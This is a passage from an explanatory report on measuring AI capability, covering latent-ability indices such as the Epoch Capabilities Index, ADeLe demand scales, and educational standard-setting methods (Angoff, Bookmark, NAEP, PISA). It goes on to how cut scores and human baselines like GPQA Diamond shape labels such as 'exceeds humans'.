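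Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, get around this by estimating a latent ability, an unobserved quantity that a statistical model infers from a pattern of test results. The approach resembles item response theory, which test designers use to put people's abilities and the difficulty of exam questions on one scale. Ho and colleagues treat a whole benchmark like a single exam question and assume that

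$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b\,(C_m - D_b)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

- $\text{score}(m,b)$ is the share of benchmark $b$ that model $m$ gets right.
- $C_m$ is the model's capability.
- $D_b$ is the benchmark's difficulty, in the same units as capability.
- $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope, which says how quickly scores rise as capability increases.
- $\sigma$ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1.

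When a model's capability equals a benchmark's difficulty, its expected score is 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate a capability of 1.60 for the GPT-4 of March 2023 and 2.65 for GPT-5 at its high reasoning setting. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, GPT-5's expected score would be $\sigma(2 \times 0.65) = \sigma(1.3)$, or 79%, and GPT-4's would be $\sigma(-0.8)$, or 31%. With a slope of 5, the expected scores would be 96% and 12%. A steeper benchmark separates models of similar capability better, but only within a narrow range, because models outside it all score near zero or near 100%.

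In practice only the scores are known, so capabilities and difficulties have to be calculated from them. Models that never took the same test can still be compared if another model took both of their tests. For example, assume that all slopes are 1 and that an easy test has a difficulty of 0. Model A scores 73% on it, and since $\sigma(1)$ is 0.73, its capability is 1. Model A also scores 27% on a harder test. Since $\sigma(-1)$ is 0.27, that test's difficulty is one unit above model A's capability, at 2. Model B takes only the harder test and scores 73%, so its capability is 3, and it would probably score about 95% on the easy test.

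Ho and colleagues used 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, roughly a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They left out models with results on three or fewer benchmarks. Real scores never fit together exactly, so a computer searched for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that together came closest to predicting all the scores, with a small penalty on extreme values.

The scores alone don't determine the scale's zero or unit, so researchers have to choose both. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty leaves the differences between them unchanged, and therefore the predictions too. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also leaves the predictions unchanged. Ho and colleagues set the scale by giving WinoGrande, an older and fairly easy benchmark, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

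The Epoch Capabilities Index uses the same method with different units. Epoch AI set Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 to put the values in a convenient range. These two points fix the scale's zero and unit, much as the freezing and boiling points of water once did for Celsius. Scores are not percentages and the index has no maximum, so it can't be divided into bands from 0 to 100. To use it for a ladder, someone would have to decide where a label like "comparable to skilled humans" starts, for instance by placing groups of people on the scale, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab did.

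A model's index value also depends on other models' results. Epoch AI refits the whole index when new results come in, so a model's value can shift slightly even if its own results have not changed. A model just above a cut score could therefore lose its label because of other models' results. An average over a fixed set of tests doesn't have this problem.

### How much one number can capture

The equation assumes that a single number captures a model's capability. Ho and colleagues say that this is not true, but they wanted to see how well the simplest version would work. It worked quite well, explaining on average 71% of the variation between models for benchmarks with more than 25 scores, and 81% for those with more than 40.

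A model's general capability does not always predict how well it does on a particular test. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests more than text, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues take this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised its models more for code and Google DeepMind more for work with images and other media. Epoch AI also warns that a specialised model may get a low index value even if it is very good in its own field.

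Epoch AI publishes separate indices for areas such as mathematics and software engineering to show how a model's abilities vary. In its example, a model with a general index of 155 has a mathematics index of 160. This means the model does as well on mathematics tests as one would expect from a model with a general index of 160, so it is relatively strong at mathematics.

A benchmark's influence on the index depends on its estimated difficulty and slope, so nobody has to set weights by hand. But someone still has to decide which benchmarks to include. If most of the hard benchmarks test coding, a model that is unusually good at coding will look unusually capable in general. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are varied, economically valuable, widely used and not yet saturated, but the available benchmarks reflect what researchers and companies like to test.

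Developers can also influence the results by publishing only their best scores or training their models with particular benchmarks in mind. Epoch AI runs some tests itself and uses independent leaderboards, which reduces the effect of selective reporting, but it has less protection against models tuned to the tests. It sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do more of this tuning. If so, the index understates how far those models are behind.

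On the newest and hardest benchmarks, nearly every model scores close to zero, so the curve is almost flat and the data contain little information about how hard each benchmark is. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for such benchmarks are probably too high.

### Comparing abilities with demands: ADeLe

An employer can't tell from a capability score of 2.65 which tasks a model can do. ADeLe (Annotated Demand Levels) is meant to help by describing questions and models in the same terms. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues rate each question from 0 to 5 on 18 dimensions, including logical reasoning, knowledge of formal sciences, and picking out relevant information. As Microsoft's *ADeLe* explains, simple arithmetic needs little quantitative reasoning, whereas a mathematical Olympiad proof needs a lot.

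The collection contains 16,108 questions from 20 existing benchmarks. Each question needed 18 ratings, about 290,000 in total, which is far too many for people to do by hand, so GPT-4o did them using a detailed written guide for each dimension. To check the guides, Zhou and colleagues had people rate a sample. On an index where 1 means perfect agreement, agreement among the human raters averaged 0.83 before they discussed their ratings, ranging from 0.70 to 0.91 across the dimensions. After the raters reached a consensus, GPT-4o's agreement with it averaged 0.86. Because the first average compares individuals with each other and the second compares GPT-4o with a consensus, they don't show that GPT-4o rates better than people.

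The next step is to find the level that a model can handle on each dimension. A question that needs a little logic and a lot of chemistry is a poor test of logic, because a model may fail it because it doesn't know the chemistry. Zhou and colleagues therefore count a question towards a dimension only if no other dimension demands a higher level. In one of their examples, three questions need level 2 at picking out relevant information, but only one counts towards that ability, since the others need level 3 or level 5 of something else.

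For each dimension, Zhou and colleagues then calculate the model's success rate at levels 1 to 5 and fit a falling curve to the five points. The model's ability is the level at which its chance of success is 50%. If a model solves 90% of the questions at level 2, 70% at level 3, 50% at level 4 and 30% at level 5, its ability is about 4. The 50% is the scale's response probability, the chance of success at which a test-taker counts as having mastered a task. A model with an ability of 4 fails half the questions at level 4, so, as they stress, the score doesn't mean that it solves most of them. If the response probability were 70%, the same model would have an ability of 3.

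Some models get ability scores above 5 even though no question is rated above 5. Their success rate at level 5 is still over 50%, so the curve has to extend beyond the data. Zhou and colleagues extend it by assuming that success falls to zero at an imaginary level 20. An ability score of 7 therefore depends partly on that assumption.

An ADeLe ability score depends on the model's own answers and the ratings of the questions, so unlike an Epoch index value, it doesn't change when someone tests another model. ADeLe also gives each model a profile instead of a single number, which makes unevenness easy to see. Among the 15 models in the study, newer ones were generally better, but not on every dimension. Larger models did better on knowledge, while models trained to reason step by step did better on logic, abstraction and social inference.

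The ratings also help explain why studies disagree about whether AI can reason. Microsoft reports that the same model can score above 90% on one "reasoning" test and below 15% on another, because the tests require very different levels of reasoning. A composite that included only the easier test would put the model in a much higher band.

### How well do demand levels predict success?

If the 18 dimensions capture what makes questions hard, they should predict which questions a model will get right. Zhou and colleagues trained a separate predictor for each model and tested it on held-out questions of familiar kinds, then on tasks and on entire benchmarks it had not trained on. They measured its performance with AUROC, the probability that the predictor gives a question the model got right a higher chance of success than one the model got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives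 1.

The following results come from versions of the predictor that used fewer inputs than the full set. The versions in the first three rows used 11 broad groups of dimensions. The version in the last row used only how unusual a question is, how hard it is to guess and how long it takes.

| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, 11 groups | 0.870 | 0.839 | 0.816 |
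| o1, 11 groups | 0.835 | 0.793 | 0.725 |
| Average of 15 models, 11 groups | 0.825 | 0.797 | 0.745 |
| Average of 15 models, three features only | 0.742 | 0.701 | 0.644 |

The predictions are better than guessing, even on new benchmarks, and much more informative than a benchmark average, which gives every new question the same odds. But they get worse as the material becomes less familiar, and an employer's own tasks are probably at least as unfamiliar as a new benchmark. They were also worse for o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, than for GPT-4o.

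Microsoft gives a more favorable figure of about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o, but this looks like a mistake. Zhou and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.881 for GPT-4o with all the dimensions, but on familiar tasks, which are the easiest case. An AUROC of 0.881 also doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

The last row of the table shows that features with little connection to ability predict a good deal about performance. A model may do well on a question because it saw something similar in training, or because the wrong multiple-choice answers are obvious. Zhou and colleagues conclude that popular benchmarks partly measure these factors instead of the intended abilities. Any composite built from those benchmarks has the same problem.

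The study also gives some evidence on how to combine uneven abilities. Zhou and colleagues built a simple formula that needs no training. For each dimension, it subtracts the question's demand from the model's ability and converts the difference into a chance of success, using the same S-shaped curve as before. It then takes a generalised mean of these chances and a value for how easy the question is to guess. An exponent of 0.25, close to the geometric mean, worked best, with an average AUROC of 0.757, compared with 0.741 for the arithmetic mean and 0.738 for the geometric mean.

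If a question needs far more of one ability than a model has, the model will probably fail, however strong it is elsewhere. An arithmetic mean gives that gap too little weight, while a geometric mean can give it too much. The differences between the rules are small, so they only modestly support penalising weak spots more than an ordinary average does. They are still better evidence than a resemblance between two percentages, because Zhou and colleagues tested the rules against thousands of answers. The formula also penalises a weakness only on questions that need the missing ability, which a composite score can't do.

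### Are equal steps equal?

People also use these scales to say how far apart two systems are, or how fast AI is improving. For that, they need an interval scale, on which one unit always stands for the same amount. Celsius is one, since going from 10 to 20 degrees is the same amount of warming as going from 20 to 30. Epoch AI thinks of its index this way, so in theory, going from 100 to 110 should be as impressive as going from 140 to 150.

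In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, Gregory Lewis argues that the distances between models come largely from the curve the statisticians assumed rather than from the data. With the S-shaped curve and a slope of 1, a model that improves from 50% to 73% on a benchmark gains about one unit, and so does a model that improves from 88% to 95%. With a straight line that stops at 0% and 100%, the first improvement is more than three times as large as the second.

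The data do not show which curve is right. Ho and colleagues tried both, and Lewis points out that they fit almost equally well, with the S-shaped curve explaining 86.4% of the variation in scores and the straight line 86.8%.

Lewis concedes that the choice of curve matters less than it may seem. Any curve that keeps rising leaves the order of the models on a benchmark unchanged, and in practice the choice mostly affects the finer distances in the index. The models' index values and their ranks correlate at about 0.97. This is reassuring for anyone who only wants to know which model is ahead, but it also means that the index's distances add little to a plain ranking. A ranking is a poor measure of how fast models improve. If a company released a hundred small upgrades instead of one big one, the top rank would rise much further, although the final model was the same.

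Lewis's larger worry is that the benchmarks change along with the models, because researchers write new ones to separate the models they currently have. By his estimate, benchmarks from 2024 onwards have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as earlier ones, and many of them test mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning. Companies began to release models trained to reason at the same time, and the index started to rise faster. The acceleration could be real, or it could partly come from giving reasoning tests to reasoning models. Researchers can use the equation to separate the two explanations only if they assume that the curve has the same basic shape for every benchmark. Without that assumption, the results show only the order of the models. Lewis calls his evidence far from conclusive, and it does not rule out a real acceleration.

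The estimated distances also surprised Ho and colleagues. In their results, the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was possibly twice as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4, although many people had found the earlier step more impressive. They suggest that there were too few results for the older models, or that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the later step feel smaller. Lewis thinks the distances are too unreliable to need explaining.

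Psychologists have argued for decades about whether distances on the scales used for human tests are meaningful, and Zhou and colleagues summarise the two sides. Some researchers think the distances are meaningful because they correspond to odds. For example, one pupil's odds of answering a certain kind of question correctly might be twice another's. Others reply that stretching or squeezing the scale in any way that preserves the order gives an equally valid scale. Lewis accepts that the odds can be real, at least if all the tests have the same slope. But twice the odds of answering a maths question correctly need not mean twice the ability at maths.

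A reader who commented on Lewis's essay argued that engineers rarely wait for a perfect scale. They take what they can measure, build a model that predicts what they care about, and keep checking whether it works. By that standard, the index can be useful even if its units are uneven, as long as it predicts something. When the index launched, Epoch AI found that a gain of 5 points roughly corresponded to a doubling of the length of the tasks a model could complete. The choice of scale still matters, because progress that forms a straight line on the index is exponential when measured by task length.

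ADeLe's levels have a somewhat firmer basis, because Zhou and colleagues tie each level to the number of people you would need to gather to find one who can answer. Hendrycks and colleagues don't tie the AGI Score's points to any such measure. They chose to count a point for planning the same as a point for moving a mouse.

### What this means for bands of equal width

The bands of the invented ladder are all about 20 points wide, but they cover unequal ranges of capability. If the composite score is the percentage of questions a system gets right, the cut scores of 20, 40, 60 and 80 correspond to capabilities of about −1.4, −0.4, 0.4 and 1.4 on the S-shaped curve with a slope of 1. The three middle bands are similar in width, between 0.8 and 1 unit each, but the top band has no upper limit. A system that improves from 80% to 99% keeps the same label even though it gains 3.2 units, more than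 the width of the three middle bands combined.

An evaluator could instead make the bands equally wide in capability, with cuts at −3, −1, 1 and 3, which correspond to scores of about 5%, 27%, 73% and 95%. A system that gets 90% of the questions right would then drop from "reliably exceeds humans" to "comparable to skilled humans", while one that gets 35% right would rise from "works in demonstrations" to "useful under supervision". Both sets of bands have equal steps, and the test results give no reason to choose one over the other.

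Counting bands is therefore a poor way to measure progress. If AI climbed two bands in two years, that is little help in predicting how long the next two will take, because they may be much wider or narrower. For the same reason, being in the middle band doesn't mean a system is halfway to the top.

Comparisons of order are safer because stretching a scale can't reverse a ranking, but changing the formula that combines the components can. The invented system that scores 95 on eight components and 20 on two beats a system that scores 70 on all ten by 80 to 70 on the arithmetic mean. The system with even scores is very slightly ahead on the geometric mean and wins by 70 to 54 on the harmonic mean.

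Equal-width bands have no special justification, so an evaluator may as well place each cut score where the band's descriptor becomes true. The band "useful under supervision" should start at the score where systems become useful under supervision, whether that is 40 or 55.

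## Who decides where one band ends and the next begins?

To find the score at which systems become "useful under supervision", someone must first decide how useful they have to be. Educators make this kind of decision for every exam with a pass mark, in a process called standard setting. It always depends on judgement, and there is no single right method, according to the National Academies' *Evaluation of the Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). The National Research Council's *Measuring Literacy* (2005) cites a researcher who had counted 38 methods and variations by 1986.

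### Ranks and standards

A norm-referenced cut score is easy to compute. An examiner who wants to pass the best 10% of candidates sorts the scores and counts down from the top. She has to choose the percentage and the group, but she doesn't have to judge any of the questions. The drawback is that 10% will pass however well or badly the group does.

Google DeepMind's Levels of AGI uses percentiles of skilled adults' performance as cut scores for machines. The machines aren't ranked against each other, so any number of them can score above the 90th percentile.

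A medical board needs a criterion-referenced cut score, because if every candidate can practise safely, every candidate should pass. But a list of scores doesn't show where safe practice begins, so examiners ask a panel of experts. Angoff and Bookmark are two common methods for turning the experts' opinions into a cut score.

### Angoff: picturing a borderline candidate

In the Angoff method, each judge reads the descriptor for a band and imagines a candidate who only just belongs in it. For every question, the judge estimates the probability that this candidate would answer correctly. The sum of a judge's estimates is the candidate's expected score, and the average of these expected scores across all judges is the cut score.

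Suppose three judges want to decide where "comparable to skilled humans" should start on a test with five tasks.

| Judge | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | 80% | 60% | 50% | 20% | 3.0 |
| B | 90% | 70% | 50% | 30% | 10% | 2.5 |
| C | 95% | 85% | 75% | 60% | 35% | 3.5 |

The average is 3 out of 5, so the cut score is 60%. The invented ladder has the same cut score, but the average now gives a reason for it. The judges don't agree very well, though. Judge B alone would have set it at 50%, and judge C at 70%.

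Imagining the borderline candidate is the difficult part. A nursing teacher has probably met many students who barely passed, but few people have similar experience with AI systems. The uneven abilities of AI systems make it even harder. A system might solve task 5 easily and fail task 1, so a judge who pictures a mediocre human professional could be wrong about both.

### Bookmark: finding the place in a booklet

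The designers of the Bookmark method wanted to give judges a simpler task. The organisers print the questions in a booklet, ordered from easiest to hardest according to how test-takers did on them. A judge starts at the front and places a bookmark at the first question where she thinks a borderline candidate's chance of answering correctly is below a set level, usually 67%. The organisers choose this level, called the response probability, in advance and use it to convert the bookmark's position into a score.

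The National Research Council used this method in July 2004 for the National Adult Literacy Survey (NALS), a US test of how well adults handle everyday texts and numbers. The 42 judges worked at nine tables. They answered the questions themselves, discussed what made some harder than others, and placed their bookmarks individually. The next day, the judges at each table discussed one another's bookmarks for almost two hours before placing them again. Before the third and final round, the judges also learned what share of American adults would fall into each band.

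These shares, called impact data, help judges check whether their standard is realistic. If it would put half the country "below basic", they may want to reconsider it. This check also makes a criterion-referenced cut score partly norm-referenced, because judges can adjust the score after seeing how people would rank.

The National Research Council's *July 2004 Bookmark Standard-Setting Session with the 1992 NALS Data* reports that 94% of the judges were satisfied or very satisfied with their table's cut scores. Other judges might still have chosen different ones. The council held another session in September and compared the results from four occasions. On a scale from 0 to 500, the cut score for "basic" reading of prose was 197, 211, 208 and 227. A repeat would probably produce a score between about 200 and 226.

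The judges agreed less about the top band. For "advanced" quantitative literacy, the corresponding range was 343 to 396, about twice as wide. Some judges complained that the test had too few hard questions to separate "intermediate" from "advanced". An AI evaluator who uses a saturated benchmark would have the same difficulty with "reliably exceeds humans", because the benchmark would have no questions hard enough to test for that band.

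### When does a system count as able to do a task?

The effect of the response probability is easy to calculate with the S-shaped curve from the Epoch Capabilities Index. For a task of difficulty $D$ and a slope of 1, a system needs the following ability $\theta$ to succeed with probability $p$:

$$\theta = D + \ln\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)$$

This gives $D$ for a 50% chance of success, $D + 0.71$ for 67% and $D + 1.39$ for 80%.

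Suppose an evaluator decides that a system is "useful under supervision" if it can fix a certain kind of software bug, a task with a difficulty of 1. The cut score is 1 if "can" means 50% of the time, 1.71 if it means 67% and 2.39 if it means 80%. A system with an ability of 2 fixes 73% of these bugs, so it gets the label under the first two definitions but not the third.

With a slope of 2, the added amounts are half as large, so the three cut scores are 1, 1.35 and 1.69, and the same system would pass under every definition. The choice of response probability therefore matters most for tasks on which success rises slowly with ability.

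In *Literacy Levels and the 80 Percent Response Probability Convention*, Kolstad calculated how much the choice of response probability mattered for the 1992 literacy survey, which had used 80%. He kept the kinds of tasks in each of the five levels as similar as possible and changed only the response probability. The table gives the percentage of American adults at each level of prose literacy.

| Response probability | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
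|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20 | 27 | 32 | 18 | 3 |
| 65% | 13 | 19 | 30 | 26 | 12 |
| 50% | 9 | 13 | 24 | 30 | 24 |

At 80%, nearly half of all adults are in the bottom two levels, which the survey's first report treated as a sign of risk. At 50%, with the same adults and the same answers, fewer than a quarter are in those levels, and the top level is eight times as large. Kolstad points out that most people in the bottom two levels had said they read and wrote English well or very well, and the strict definition of "can do" may explain part of the difference between their self-ratings and their levels.

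### Can judges correct for the response probability?

In the Bookmark method, the response probability (the chance of success that counts as "likely") shouldn't affect the cut score, provided the judges adjust for it. Suppose a judge's borderline system has an ability of 2. If "likely" means 50%, she should put her bookmark where the tasks reach a difficulty of 2. If it means 67%, she should put it at 1.29, and if it means 80%, at 0.61. The organisers then add 0, 0.71 or 1.39 respectively, so the cut score is 2 every time. But if she leaves her bookmark at 1.29 for all three percentages, the cut score will be 1.29, 2 or 2.68.

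The National Research Council tested this in the July session by giving different tables different response probabilities. For the lower end of "basic" quantitative literacy, the results were:

| Response probability | Median bookmark (question number) | Cut score | Adults below "basic" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 14 | 283 | 52% |
| 67% | 10.5 | 244 | 29% |
| 50% | 11 | 235 | 25% |

In one extreme case, the judges with the 80% instruction went furthest in the booklet when they should have stopped earliest. Across all the bands and subjects, judges tended to move their bookmarks in the right direction, but by too little to cancel the effect of the different instructions. Afterwards, 27 of 37 judges correctly said which way they would have to move a bookmark if the instructions changed. They seem to have understood the idea but been unable to judge how far to move the bookmark.

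Later research supports this. *The Choice of Response Probability in Bookmark Standard Setting* describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned experts to use a response probability of 67% or 80% and got substantially different cut scores. *An Experimental Study of the Internal Consistency of Judgments* reports that booklet difficulty also affected the cut scores, which shouldn't happen if judges have a stable borderline candidate in mind.

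The method's developers had anticipated this criticism. They argued that a cut score can be valid even if the judges understand response probability poorly, just as someone can validly interpret a test score without knowing statistical theory. The comparison is weak because the judges' estimates make up the cut score, while someone who reads a test score doesn't produce it. The National Research Council gave a better defense. It had chosen qualified judges, trained them carefully and given them time, and people find probabilities difficult in general. It therefore kept the method and used 67% in September.

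### Is there a correct response probability?

Testing programmes have used different values. NAEP, the national assessment of American pupils, once used 80%, and the adult literacy survey adopted the same value so that results would be comparable. NAEP then switched to 65% for written answers, so the adult survey had a stricter standard than the one for schoolchildren. The South Carolina Department of Education's *2017 Grade 3 Reading SC READY Standard Setting Report* used 50%, as ADeLe does for AI models.

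There is a mathematical argument for 67%. With the S-shaped curve and a slope of 1, the information that a task provides about ability is $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the chance of success. The share of this information that comes from correct answers is

$$p \cdot p(1-p) = p^2(1-p),$$

which is largest when $p = 2/3$. But if wrong answers count as well, the quantity to maximise is $p(1-p)$, and the best value is 50%. The argument works only for someone who has already decided to ignore what can be learned from failures. *Some Problems With the Analytical Argument in Support of RP67* also disputes it, and notes that the argument matters to the method's supporters because they recommend 67% as the answer to judges' failure to adjust.

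Survey analysts defended 80% on the grounds that people who succeed half the time have not mastered a task. Kolstad accepts this but replies that the argument supports any value well above 50%, such as 70% or 85%. A high value also has the drawback of classing many people as unable to do tasks they usually get right.

Kolstad adds that someone who wants to report what people *can't* do should use a low value such as 20%, so that those who fall short are very unlikely to succeed. Similarly, an evaluator could say that an AI system with an ability of 2 can do tasks up to a difficulty of 0.61, using the 80% standard, and can't do tasks above 3.39, using the 20% standard. Neither statement would be safe for tasks between those difficulties. A company that wants to advertise a skill and a regulator who wants to rule out a dangerous one should therefore use different cut scores.

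### The dispute over NAEP

NAEP is a case where cut scores became politically important. Congress created the National Assessment Governing Board in 1988, and the law gives it authority and responsibility for developing the achievement levels, according to the Board's *Response to Evaluation of NAEP Achievement Levels for Mathematics and Reading* (2017). The Board began reporting results by level with the 1992 tests. Its panels used a modified Angoff method for multiple-choice and short-answer questions and a different method for longer answers.

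Several groups reviewed the levels between 1991 and 1993, including the General Accounting Office, which audited government programmes for Congress. They generally concluded that the levels didn't necessarily reflect what educators thought pupils should know, and that the descriptors didn't match the tests. Some critics, including a 1999 committee of the National Research Council, blamed the Angoff method because they thought estimating a borderline pupil's chances of answering each question correctly was too complex for judges.

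Evidence supported these complaints. The judges' cut scores varied considerably, and the same judges set different standards for easy and hard questions and for different question formats. The National Academy of Education also asked teachers to sort their own pupils into the bands by comparing the descriptors with the pupils' classwork. This and other comparisons with outside evidence led it to conclude that the cut scores were very high.

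Other specialists, including Ronald Hambleton and Michael Kane, thought the standards were defensible. Hambleton and ten co-authors published a formal response to the critics in 2000. Defenders could point out that licensing and certification boards widely used the same method. Comparisons with other tests were also disputed. Critics had used results from the SAT, a college admissions test, to argue that too few pupils were reaching the top NAEP bands, but the SAT has a different purpose and different test-takers.

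The Board lowered the cut scores in mathematics by one standard error, left those in reading unchanged and published the results without doing the further studies that reviewers had asked for. In 1994 Congress gave the levels "trial" status until an evaluation found them reasonable, valid and informative to the public, and they still had that status more than twenty years later.

The National Academies then evaluated the levels again and found that the Board had chosen its panels carefully and documented its procedures well, and that some of its innovations had since become best practice. But the Board had never resolved the inconsistencies in the judgements. It had also rewritten the descriptors after the panels had set the cut scores, so pupils were receiving labels whose official meaning the panels had never considered.

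Even so, the National Academies advised against new cut scores. They thought there was evidence to support new ones, but changing them would have broken a record of more than twenty years when many states were already changing their tests. By then, the levels had gained a kind of validity through familiarity. The Academies recommended revising the descriptors to fit the existing cut scores, and dropping the "trial" label once everything matched.

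*National Assessment Governing Board Updates NAEP Achievement Levels*, from the National Association of Elementary School Principals, reports that the Board spent two years updating its policy in response, and quotes a statement that the evaluation had "solidified" the levels' value. That summary is generous. Continuity is a good reason to keep a cut score, but it applies to almost any cut score that has been in use long enough.

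### How PISA builds its levels

The OECD's PISA tests put pupils and tasks on the same scale, so the tasks in a level's range show what pupils at that level can do. In the OECD's statistical model, a task's difficulty is the point at which pupils have a 50% chance of success. When the OECD describes mastery, it often places the task higher, at the point where pupils have a 62% chance.

Under this rule, a pupil can be at a level without being able to do every task in it. If a level is 0.8 units wide and all tasks have a slope of 1, a pupil at the very bottom of the level has a 62% chance on its easiest tasks and a 42% chance on its hardest, so she gets about half of them right. A pupil at the very top has chances of 78% and 62%, and gets about 70% right overall.

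The OECD also singles out some levels as important. In science, Level 2 is the baseline. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that around three-quarters of pupils across OECD countries reached it and that 7% reached the highest levels. The new test of computational problem solving has levels but no formal baseline. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results (Volume I)* describes Level 3 only as the point at which pupils begin to show skills solid enough for rapid progress. A scale can therefore be divided into levels without anyone deciding which level is good enough. AI band labels often combine the two steps. "Useful under supervision", for example, marks off a range of scores and also classes the systems in it as good enough for a certain kind of work.

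### Where AI cut scores come from

Levels of AGI divides its bands at round numbers, the 50th, 90th and 99th percentiles. If skill follows a bell curve, the 50th percentile is the average, the 90th is 1.28 standard deviations above it, and the 99th is 2.33 above it. Cutoffs at the 50th, 84th and 98th percentiles would be more evenly spaced, about one standard deviation apart, but harder to remember.

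A percentile also doesn't show whether the work is good enough. A system that matched the median airline pilot could land a plane safely, while one that matched the median stock picker might do no better than chance, yet both would be rated "Competent". But people can understand what the 90th percentile means without a panel to explain it, and a developer can't easily reinterpret it after seeing the results.

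The OECD's AI Capability Indicators depend much more on expert judgement. Each level has a written description, but most have no cut score. Twenty-five researchers reviewed the scales for the OECD. Some assessed whether the whole framework was comprehensive, and others examined individual scales in their own fields.

Peer review of this kind can catch a badly worded descriptor or a missing ability, but it doesn't show whether another group of experts would have given the same ratings. The National Research Council tried to find that out by repeating its sessions. The OECD could test it by giving two separate panels the same evidence and comparing their ratings. Its planned monthly survey of experts, modelled on a long-running panel of economists, could serve a similar purpose if the OECD published the spread of answers as well as the average.

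Evenly spaced bands can have a reason behind them. Analysts for the 1992 literacy survey studied what made its tasks hard and noticed that the demands on readers shifted roughly every 50 points, so they rounded the cut scores to 225, 275, 325 and 375. No one has studied what changes at 40 or 60 on the invented ladder.

An evaluator who wanted to set a standard by human judgment could adapt the method that the National Academy of Education used with teachers. People who had worked with a range of AI systems would sort them into "useful under supervision" and "not yet useful" without seeing their scores. The evaluator would then set the cut score where it best separated the two groups. With this method, nobody has to imagine a borderline system or assume which tasks should be easy for a machine. But it requires enough systems near the cut score, and users whose work resembles the work the label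 is meant to cover.

### What makes a cut score defensible?

Evaluators cannot find the exact score at which a system becomes "useful" by collecting more data. They can still have good reasons to draw a line and to put it in a particular place, although critics could argue that every cut score is arbitrary and that evaluators should publish only the scores. Most countries, for example, have good reasons to set a voting age and to set it near eighteen, even though nothing happens to a person's judgement on that birthday. NAEP's technical director similarly called its response probability of 65% arbitrary but carefully chosen for its purpose.

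Kane argues that evidence about how a policy decision was made is widely accepted as a basis for evaluating it, and a cut score is partly a policy decision. On this view, a convention is enough if the reasoning behind it is public. Evaluators should report who set the cut score, its purpose, the response probability used, and how much the judges disagreed. Others can then object to a particular step or use the published scores to draw a different line for a different purpose.

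The history of NAEP suggests two additions. First, the descriptor and the cut score have to stay together, so a change to one should prompt a review of the other. Second, the judges should have no stake in the result. Their independence matters more for AI than for schools, because impact data for an AI scale would be a list of products and the labels they would receive. A panel chosen by a developer could see in the final round that the developer's new model would narrowly miss a label, and lower the cut score to let it pass. Fixing the cut scores before anyone tests the model would prevent that.

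Where to draw the line between bands is a matter of convention, but however carefully evaluators draw it, the descriptor can still be wrong about what systems at that line can do. The National Research Council published its literacy descriptors with a note that people at a given level would be likely to succeed at such tasks two times out of three. An AI evaluator could do the same for "useful under supervision" by listing typical tasks and stating how often a system at the bottom of the band completes them.

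## Which humans does "exceeds humans" refer to?

A definition of "reliably exceeds humans" needs to specify which humans, as well as the tasks and success rates, because the label may be true of one group of people and false of another. For example, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab lists three human scores for GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology.

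| Who answered | Score |
|---|---|
| Experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in the question's field (original study) | 81.2% |
| PhD-level experts whom OpenAI recruited | 69.7% |
| Skilled non-experts who had or were pursuing a PhD in another field (original study) | 21.9% |

In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* announced that o1 was the first model to surpass human experts on the test. It scored 77.3%, above OpenAI's experts but about four points below those in the original study. OpenAI added that o1 was not more capable than a PhD in all respects, only better at some problems that a PhD should be able to solve.

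The lower expert score is probably the fairer one. The test's makers picked the Diamond questions from a larger set, mainly keeping those that their experts had answered correctly and most of their non-experts had got wrong. This raised the experts' score and lowered the non-experts' score, which was below the 25% expected from guessing. OpenAI's recruits saw the questions only after the selection, so it didn't raise their score in the same way.

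Readers often can't tell which people a published figure describes. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA*, a guide to running the test, credits the 69.7% figure to the original paper, while the Policy Lab credits it to OpenAI. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark* gives 65% for experts and 34% for non-experts, which look like results for the larger set of questions.

An expert baseline of this kind also doesn't describe any single person. The experts in the original study answered questions in their own fields, while a model answers questions in every field. Suppose each of three fields supplies a third of the questions, and a physicist gets 81% in physics and 22% in the other two. Her overall score is about 42%. A model that gets 50% in every field would beat her overall, as well as a chemist and a biologist with similar scores, although each of the three is far better than the model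 in their own field.

The best models now score above all these baselines. GPT-4 scored 39% in 2023, according to OpenAI, and GPT-6 Astra scores 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis. Vals AI has archived its *GPQA Diamond* page because it no longer runs the saturated test on new models. The choice of experts still affects when models appear to have overtaken them, and it matters on any test where models and people have similar scores.

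### What is wrong with most human baselines?

Kevin Wei and colleagues reviewed human baselines in 2025 and concluded that they were not rigorous or well documented enough to support firm comparisons between people and AI. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026), which Wei co-wrote, mentions three of the faults: many samples are small or consist of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models often answer different sets of questions, and many studies don't report how uncertain the human score is.

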